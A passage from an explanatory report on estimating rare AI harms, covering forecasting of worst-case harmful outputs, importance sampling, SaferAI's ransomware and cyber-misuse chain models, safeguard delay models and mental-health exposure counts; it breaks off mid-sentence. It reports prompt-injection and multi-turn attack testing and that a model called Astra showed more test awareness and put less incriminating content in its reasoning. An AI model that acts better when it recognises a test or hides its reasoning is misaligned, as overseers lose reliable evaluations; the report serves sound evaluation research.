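To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared its forecasts with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead. For a safety estimate, this difference matters more than the average error, because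 developers are more likely to release a model when its risk is underestimated.

The method can be far off, though. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but even a small error can matter when multiplied by 500 million messages.

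For most of the experiments, the researchers also took a shortcut by computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's calculations, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with real sampled answers also gave good forecasts, which correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

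Two limits matter most for a large deployment. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and the researchers checked it across at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of the example's traffic spans nearly six orders. Jones and colleagues argue that going further needs "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. The line does need to be only slightly longer, but that isn't evidence that it stays straight.

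Developers could also make forecasts more accurate by changing the model itself. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning AI agents so that a forecast from a small set of tasks better estimates their worst case in a large set. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly higher failure rate in exchange for being able to forecast it.

### Reweighting answers from a second model

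The Gumbel-tail method needs the elicitation probability of each test query, which takes a lot of computation to measure when the answer is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes get a harmful reply. They put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% got at least one harmful reply.

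The second figure, 74%, is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. Many of these requests were probably still very safe on any single try, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. The extra tries also changed the ranking of models. Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, tied with this model at 1.6% on single answers but scored only 63.9% after 10,000.

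Sampling on this scale requires a very accurate grader. If the grading software wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to have produced at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. Before relying on a figure like 74%, a reader would want to know how many of the flagged answers a person had checked.

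Their way to avoid the 10,000 samples is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester draws answers from a second model that gives harmful answers much more often, then corrects for the difference. For a query c, the estimate from k answers is

estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum, over all k answers x, of h(x) × p(x|c) / q(x|c)

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x|c) is the probability that the model under test gives that answer, and q(x|c) is the probability that the second model gives it. The weight p/q scales each harmful answer down by however many times more likely the second model is to give it.

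Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer to some query 1 time in 10,000, and the second model gives those harmful answers half the time. Of 500 answers from the second model, about 250 are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the sum is 250 × 0.0002 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct figure. A sample of 500 answers from the tested model would have had a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer at all.

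In the experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Over many repetitions, the estimate is right on average, as long as the second model can produce every answer the tested model can. A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose half of the harmful probability in the example comes from a kind of answer that the second model gives only once in a million. Then 500 samples will almost always miss it, and the estimate will be half what it should be. If such an answer does turn up, its large weight raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a second model that stays close to the tested model.

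They could check the results only where plain sampling still works. With 10,000 samples, a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces about one harmful answer, which is too few for a good comparison. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion for one query. Nobody can confirm those by counting, so it is safer to read them as "very small".

The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Another model wrote 25 non-adversarial rephrasings of each of 309 requests from the set. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rephrasing. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording, and a low figure for one wording is almost no evidence about another. Developers need the spread over many wordings. When the researchers used 30% of the rephrased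 requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, the predictions were reliable. Importance sampling supplies the elicitation probabilities, and the extreme value theory used by Jones and colleagues extends them to more queries.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from small models that do not reason step by step before answering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* raises the safety objection that the method works by causing many failures during the test. These failures do little harm if they are just text that a researcher deletes afterwards, but they could be serious if an agent has access to real systems.

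Researchers are also developing other ways to estimate the same numbers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a general toolkit for generating and measuring rare outputs, and tests it on a model trained to write children's stories. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that one approach, based on the model's internal activity, tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which is safer than underestimating it.

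### Which method for which frequency

The three methods measure different rates. Replays give a rate per message across all traffic. Importance sampling gives a rate per answer to one query, and the Gumbel-tail method gives the worst such rate among many queries. To turn a rate per answer into a rate per message, a developer multiplies it by the share of messages that make that kind of query, as Yu and colleagues did. If one message in 100,000 asks for something dangerous and the model complies 1 time in 10,000, it complies with a dangerous request once in a billion messages, or about once every two days at the traffic level in the example.

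Harm A is too rare to measure by replaying random messages, but the same arithmetic shows how to measure it with a targeted sample. Suppose that 1% of messages ask about money and that all the harmful financial advice occurs in those, so the rate among them is 1 in 10,000. A replay of a million messages about money would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, while a million random messages would contain about one. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of skewed sampling, with a correction afterwards, as a next step for their method. Its weakness is that it assumes all the failures occur in the kind of messages the developer chose to sample.

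For the example deployment, this gives a rough guide:

| Failures per message | Failures a day | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1 in 200,000 | more than 2,500 | replay a random sample of recent traffic |
| 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20 million | 25 to 2,500 | replay only the riskiest 1% of messages, then multiply by 1% |
| less than 1 in 20 million | fewer than 25 | importance sampling for queries that the developer can list; the Gumbel-tail method to extend the result to more queries of the same kind |

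The boundaries shift with the size of the sample and of the risky group. In the bottom row, the answer will often be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so it is more accurate to give a range than a single number.

### Users who adapt and models that recognise tests

All three methods treat queries as if users sent them without regard to the result, but some users try again after a refusal, change the wording, and share whatever works.

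Replayed conversations contain the tricks that people used on the old model, which may not be the ones they would try on the new one. Replaying also tests only the next reply, so it misses users who read a refusal and try something else. If the new model has abilities that the old one lacked, nobody in the sample will have asked for them. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would still work after such a change.

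A more specific weakness of the Gumbel-tail method is that it assumes each query arrives once when it forecasts how bad the worst query will be. In the earlier table, the worst of 100,000 queries causes a failure 10% of the time, so it adds 0.1 expected failures. If the user who wrote it posts it on a forum and 1,000 people each send it once, it adds 100. The forecast of the worst elicitation probability is still correct, but the query's expected failures are a thousand times higher.

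Importance sampling correctly estimates the chance that one attempt with one wording succeeds, but attackers can retry and rephrase. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, someone who uses a script to make 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and rephrasing may work much sooner. For such attackers, the chance of success within a given number of attempts is more useful than the rate per message. The Astra system card scores one of its tests this way. Automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. In a separate test, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document try to hijack the model, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

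Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Replays are the least affected by this problem. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in standard test sets. But several of the categories in the replays rely on a grader that reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the grader could count fewer lies even if the model lies just as often.

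The other two methods lack this protection. Their queries usually come from a benchmark or another model, and a capable model may well recognize them as tests. If it does and becomes more careful, every elicitation probability in the sample is too low, and the fitted line carries the error into the estimate for the whole deployment. Importance sampling does not correct this, because its weights come from the tested model's own probabilities during the test, so the estimate is accurate only for how the model behaves when tested. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, reported in September 2026 that Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently before release, concluded that this made its own results much less informative.

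## Estimating misuse as a chain of actors, attempts and steps

For harm A, multiplying a misbehaviour rate by the number of messages gives the number of times users get harmful advice. This doesn't work for harm B. Suppose each of the criminals' 1,000 attempts a year takes 500 messages to the assistant. Those 500,000 messages are one in every 365,000 it receives, almost three times as common as harmful advice. Yet they lead to 20 successful attacks a year, while harm A leads to 1,825 losses. Many of the messages would look harmless on their own, such as a request to translate an email or fix a script. If the developer halved the share of these messages that the assistant answers, the number of attacks might not halve, because a criminal who is refused can ask again, use another tool or do the work by hand.

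To estimate misuse, an assessor therefore has to start from the attackers: how many there are, how often they try, and how likely each attempt is to get past the victim's defences. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models connect AI's skill at cyberattacks with the harm that could follow. One of the most detailed comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. The estimate for harm B already follows its basic formula. The full method of Murray and colleagues has six steps:

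1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Split each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of an attempt, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate all of these numbers for a world without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
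6. Combine the numbers into an annual harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### From 560 combinations to ten gangs

The team describes each attack by its actor, target and method. Five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack give 560 combinations. The team dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, along with near-duplicates and those where it expected AI to make little difference. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past. The nine that remained range from amateurs committing invoice fraud to a state stealing missile designs.

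This selection makes the work manageable, but it leaves out attacks without precedent, such as an AI agent that spreads a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this gap because they look only 12 months ahead. The gap would be harder to justify for a product that people will use for five years.

One of the nine scenarios shows how much estimation goes into a single factor. It concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Nobody publishes the number of such gangs, so the team worked it out in stages:

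- about 700 groups of all sizes rent ransomware from specialist suppliers
- about 200 of them are gangs of roughly ten people
- 40% of those attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80
- 40% of those both copy and encrypt the data, which leaves 32
- 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10

Published figures for the fourth stage ran from 30% to 96%, partly because they counted different things. The team settled on 10 gangs as the most likely number, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. With its other central estimates, the risk without AI is

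10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team compared this estimate with what criminals are known to earn. It implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member, before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much, victims would pay about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is a useful check on the product but not on the individual factors, since half as many gangs with twice the success rate would give the same total.

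A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is only one reviewer, and an expert who spots planted errors may still make the same unintentional mistakes as the team.

### Combining the steps of an attempt

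The 6.4% is itself a product. The scenario has nine uncertain steps, including getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the data. Each has a chance of between 50% and about 90%. An attacker who has to pass every step faces what engineers call an AND gate:

P(all steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability here is the chance that an attacker passes a step, given that they have passed all the earlier ones. The nine steps here each have at least a 50% chance of success, but the whole attack fails about 15 times out of 16. Consistent errors also compound. If the experts set every probability 10% too low, the product is 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what it should be.

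When an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the steps form an OR gate. Provided that the routes succeed or fail independently, the formula is the same as for aggregate risk over many queries:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Harm B's 2% could come from a chain like this. Suppose that a criminal group can get into a company by deceiving an employee, which works 12% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 9% of the time. A group that tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.88 × 0.91 ≈ 20%. Once inside, it has a 25% chance of reaching valuable data and then a 40% chance of doing damage with it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2%, and

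200 groups × 5 attempts × 2% = 20 successful attacks a year

The type of gate matters as much as the numbers. If trying one route would expose the group and rule out the other, each attempt gets only one chance to enter, an arrangement Murray and colleagues call a CHOICE gate. If half the attempts use each route, the average chance of getting in is 10.5%, and the total drops to between 10 and 11 successful attacks a year.

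An AI could raise the total by making attempts more frequent or by making them more likely to work:

| Change to harm B | Calculation | Successful attacks a year | Failed attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 × 5 × 2% | 20 | 980 |
| twice as many attempts | 200 × 10 × 2% | 40 | 1,960 |
| twice the success rate | 200 × 5 × 4% | 40 | 960 |
| both | 200 × 10 × 4% | 80 | 1,920 |

Doubling either factor doubles the number of successful attacks, but no step can succeed more than 100% of the time. The last step of harm B now works 40% of the time, so an AI that improved it could multiply successful attacks by at most 2.5. The number of attempts has no such ceiling, and a group with an AI agent that works unattended might go from 5 attempts a year to 500. But doubling the attempts also gives defenders twice as many failures to learn from, which makes the attempts easier to notice.

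In the cyber study, "efficacy uplift" is an increase in the success rate and "volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attempts. Compared with a world without AI, where the 200 groups succeed 1% of the time, harm B has an efficacy uplift of two and no volume uplift. Increases in several factors multiply. If AI raised the number of groups, the attempts per group, the success rate and the damage per attack by 50% each, annual harm would be about five times as high.

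### From a benchmark score to an estimate

To find out how much AI changes each factor, Murray and colleagues look for key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a risk. The most direct evidence would come from experiments in which people attempt part of an attack with and without AI. These are expensive, and each new model makes the results obsolete, so the team uses benchmarks instead. It examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

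The team sorts the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picks several as markers. For each marker, it asks experts to suppose that this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that AI is to get through a given step. The answers link any score to a value for each factor, so the team can assess a later model from its score without consulting a new panel of experts.

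The questioning follows the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. Stating this confidence makes experts less prone to overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers individually. The team combines only the revised estimates. Its simulation draws all its numbers from one expert at a time, so disagreement between experts widens the final range instead of being averaged out.

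Collecting these estimates from experts is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

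The link from benchmark to attack is weak in places. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team linked ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well attackers can encrypt data. The team acknowledges that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

The method also assumes that an AI which solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The best BountyBench result the team knew of at the time came from an OpenAI system that had solved five of the 47 tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The team added up the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks had a smaller sum (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). It then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This describes the system poorly, because it failed 12 of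 those 14 tasks and solved three much harder ones.

### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised expected harm above the level without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, where the AI estimators expected AI to help attackers research victims and write personalized emails. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks would raise the risk considerably further. The results do not show AI consistently helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

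In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The AI estimators thought that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the way the method turns a range into an average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an estimator gives a range of 1 to 40 with 10 as the most likely value, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 16 while keeping 10 as the most likely value lowers the mean to 10.2, and the estimated risk falls by a quarter. The AI estimators often narrowed the ranges in this way. The narrowing probably makes some of the increases in the other scenarios too small.

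The team used a logarithmic scale to compare how much each factor contributed to the changes, so a factor that quadrupled counted twice as much as one that doubled. No factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor because, in the AI-generated estimates, the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure limited it. That reasoning is somewhat doubtful for AI agents, which can do much of the work that used to limit how many attempts a small gang could make.

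For ransomware against smaller companies, the AI estimators' most likely values changed only modestly:

| Factor | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With an AI that solves all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values of all the factors, including the steps the table leaves out, gives about 2.4 times the baseline harm for the AI of late 2025 and 5.3 times for the more capable one. The uncertainty is far larger than either increase. In the team's simulation, the 90% range for the AI of late 2025 ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of 200, and the range probably still understates the harm from the few most destructive attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing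 decisions on the exact numbers.

The same scenario is the only one that both human experts and the AI estimated. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Since the other eight scenarios rely on the AI alone, the published increases may be much too low. Nobody can yet say which estimates are closer to the truth, because there are no data on real attacks to compare them with.

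Both groups made odd mistakes. The AI sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that this model could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a value only a third as large. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The human experts disagreed with one another much more than the AI's invented specialists did. The specialists' closer agreement is probably a weakness, because five personas of one model share the same knowledge and tendencies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

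*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using AI estimators because they are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates and to repeat them as threats change. This is an advantage because one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. But repeating the estimates cannot remove an error that the AI model makes every time.

The study's "current" AI is also out of date. Its Cybench level came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic ran. By July 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on their own. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to today's models. Until somebody adds harder tasks, though, the method will give all models that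 solve every task the same risk estimate, however much their abilities differ.

### Turning an attacker's lost time into harm

The cyber study assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. A developer with safeguards needs to know how much they reduce the harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. The developer pays testers to try to get the AI to answer a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. It then adds the time attackers would lose to account bans, which it measures in a separate test.

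Their model then calculates annual harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds. f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the marginal risk.

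Safeguards enter through the curve p(t). Suppose that an attacker needs r answers and would get Q of them a day from an unprotected assistant, so the work takes r/Q days. If safeguards add E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

(The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for an unprotected assistant, which its own definitions show to be a slip.)

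The model is meant for individuals with little expertise and less than $30,000, but the arithmetic also works for harm B. Suppose that the safeguards double the time that every task takes, and that the 1,000 attempts a year divide as follows:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
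| 20 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 40 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 80 days | 20% | 3.5% | 10% | 6% |
| **Successful attacks a year** | | **10** | **48** | **20** |

An attacker with 40 days gets only 20 days' worth of help from the safeguarded assistant, so their chance of success is 2%, the same as for an attacker with 20 days and an unprotected assistant. Weighting each row by its share of attempts gives the totals. The unprotected assistant would add 38 attacks a year to the 10 that happen anyway, while the safeguarded one adds 10. The safeguards therefore remove about three quarters of the added harm, although they stop nobody outright. Multiplying the 10 added attacks by the average damage per attack would give the added yearly harm in money.

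Unlike refusal rates, this calculation shows whether a delay of a given length matters. The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If all of them were willing to spend 80 days, the safeguarded assistant would add 25 attacks a year instead of 10. Developers can measure the delay, but they have to rely on experts to estimate attackers' patience and both curves.

Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious inputs. Two of the assumptions matter for harm B. The number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out any increase in volume, which could be the main effect of an AI agent. The model also assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however slow it becomes. With strong enough safeguards, the formula would give fewer than the 10 attacks a year expected without the assistant. Real attackers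 would give up on the assistant and work without AI, so an assessor should not let the estimate fall below that level.

### Does the chain add anything to the guesses?

Expert judgement supplies most of the numbers in both methods. When SaferAI's approach appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that it would be better to ask the experts directly about the outcome. Experts know things about a model that two benchmark scores do not capture, and a chain of narrow questions may keep them from using that knowledge. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some of their experts had objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were asked to estimate.

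*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimated the risk directly by asking 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several stated levels of ability. This method is quicker than building a chain, and it covers routes to disaster that nobody has thought to list. But if one specialist answers 0.3% and another answers 3%, their answers don't show whether they disagree about how many people would try, how hard the biology is or how well governments would respond.

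A chain can also be less accurate than a direct guess. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that listing steps will miss some routes that an expert would implicitly include in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different attacks at different steps, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could happen. Nobody has shown that multiplying separate estimates gives a better forecast than asking experts for a single overall estimate.

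The stronger argument for the chain is that it turns a vague disagreement into questions that people can investigate. When the nine experts discussed how many new gangs AI would create, some argued that technical skill was not the main barrier. One large ransomware supplier had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a group with a reputation. Others expected newcomers to do without a supplier and use old ransomware code that anyone can download. Researchers can look for evidence on each of these points, which they could not do with a single estimate of total harm.

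Some of the links can also be tested directly. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per ransomware gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and the companies see no rise, the estimate is probably wrong. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests other signs to watch, such as AI-written code in malware samples and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums. The results of all these tests are hard to interpret because defences and AI models improve at the same time, but a prediction about one step is still easier to check than one about worldwide losses.

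It therefore makes sense to do both, since asking a panel one more question takes little time. Suppose the experts who supplied the numbers for harm B also guessed, without using a chain, that there would be 60 successful attacks a year. The gap between 60 and the chain's estimate of 20 would suggest that they have in mind something the chain leaves out, such as more groups or another way into companies. Asking them what it is would probably improve the estimate more than refining the 2% further.

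## Estimating who and what is exposed

The estimate for harm B multiplies by 1,000 attack attempts a year, and the estimate for harm A multiplies by 182.5 billion messages. Both numbers are exposure, but neither is the figure that companies usually announce, which is the number of users. An assessor can easily confuse four different counts:

| What to count | In the example deployment | A harm that depends on it |
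|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | growing emotionally dependent on the assistant |
| Messages | 500 million a day | harm A, bad advice |
| People affected who are not users | 1 million a year, if each of the 20 attacks exposes 50,000 customers' records | harm B, cyberattack |
| Systems that an agent can reach | none, while the assistant only writes text | an agent deleting files or sending money |

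It is easy to overlook people who don't use the system, because they don't appear in the developer's logs. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. These links do not establish that the chatbot caused any of the deaths. But if it did contribute to the shooting, the victims could have been harmed without ever having an account.

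### How a small share becomes a large number

The best-known public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users each week show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion |
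|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, the total that the newsletter Platformer used for the same conversion. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The last column is a projection that assumes the shares have not changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new user total but no new shares. With 50% more users, a developer has to cut the model's failure rate by a third to keep the number of bad replies constant.

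Mistaking the 0.01% of messages for a share of users would give 80,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania instead of 560,000. For suicide, the two shares also measure different things, since the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users includes only explicit ones.

Adding the rows is also a mistake, because one person can appear in all three. At 800 million users, the rows cover between 1.2 million and about 3 million different people. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* gives 2.4 million people with suicidal thoughts, twice 0.15% of 800 million. That figure may include the separate group with emotional attachment.

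The period over which people are counted makes a larger difference. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total is 560,000 if they are the same people every week and 29 million if they are different people each time. The weekly figure alone isn't enough to tell which is closer. Differing periods also complicate comparisons between companies. TVN24's Polish news report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that OpenAI counts weekly users while Google and Meta count monthly ones.

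OpenAI also accepts some false alarms so that its software misses fewer real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users are real cases, and the software finds nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07% of users (0.018% + 0.05%), and nearly three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

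Even a perfect count would measure exposure, not harm. Many people in crisis would be in crisis without ChatGPT, and some of them get good advice from it. To estimate the harm, an outsider would need to know how often the model answers such people badly. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about self-harm and suicide by about 65%, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Outsiders can't infer the rate from OpenAI's test scores of 91% and 92%, because the company chose unusually difficult conversations for those tests.

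A message may also be too small a unit to count. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which each conversation looks harmless and the danger appears only when someone reads several together. A count of dangerous messages would miss the people in these cases.

### From benchmark failures to harm in a deployment

The copyright calculation by Yu and colleagues, which turned a benchmark failure rate into a cost of about $10,000 a year, is a Fermi estimate, a rough multiplication used when data are poor. It is for a platform with 1,000 daily users who send ten queries each. The example deployment handles 50,000 times as many queries, so at the same rates it would face about 18,000 lawsuits or payments a year. Yet Yu and colleagues report only 3,944 new federal copyright cases a year in the United States, against all defendants.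 The method is reasonable for a small platform, but for a deployment this large, the number of rights holders willing to sue would be a better measure of exposure than the number of messages, because a publisher that finds a million copied passages files one lawsuit.

The researchers have since applied the approach to US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental health advice, a group they put at 5.4 million. They multiply this number by an assumed number of conversations per month, each chatbot's share of users and the prevalence of each problem among teenagers. For suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the "good" level 12.5% of the time. But because they assigned ChatGPT 59% of users and Claude 3%, the researchers estimated 46,200 interactions a month for ChatGPT and 2,300 for Claude.

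After weighting by severity and by how far the replies fell short, they estimated a potential burden 14 times as large for OpenAI's model. Its exposure was 20 times as large, so it did somewhat better per conversation. The estimate is rough. By this formula, Google's Gemini, with 10% of users, should have about a sixth of ChatGPT's interactions, but the published figure is nearly a third, so one of the inputs is probably wrong.

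A more basic weakness is that the prevalence figures come from a survey of teenagers in general. Using them for chatbot conversations assumes that a teenager who has attempted suicide asks a chatbot for help about as often as any other teenager who uses one for advice. If teenagers who have attempted suicide ask more often, the estimate is too low.

### Why a headcount fails

Average use hides large differences between people. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but just under 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. People also differ in what they ask about. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel in which 13.1% of those aged 13 to 21 had consulted AI for mental health advice, rising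 to 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21.

The failure rate can depend on the kind of use. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 AI model versions. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to role play and creative writing about suicide. Someone who expresses distress through a story may therefore face a higher risk than the average user, and a bad reply may do them more harm.

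Suppose the 50 million users of the example deployment fall into two groups. Severity is measured in arbitrary units, where 1 is the harm to a typical user.

| Group | Share of users | Probability of harm per user per year | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 99% | 1 in a million | 1 | 49.5 |
| Vulnerable users | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2,500 |

An assessor who knows only the averages would calculate:

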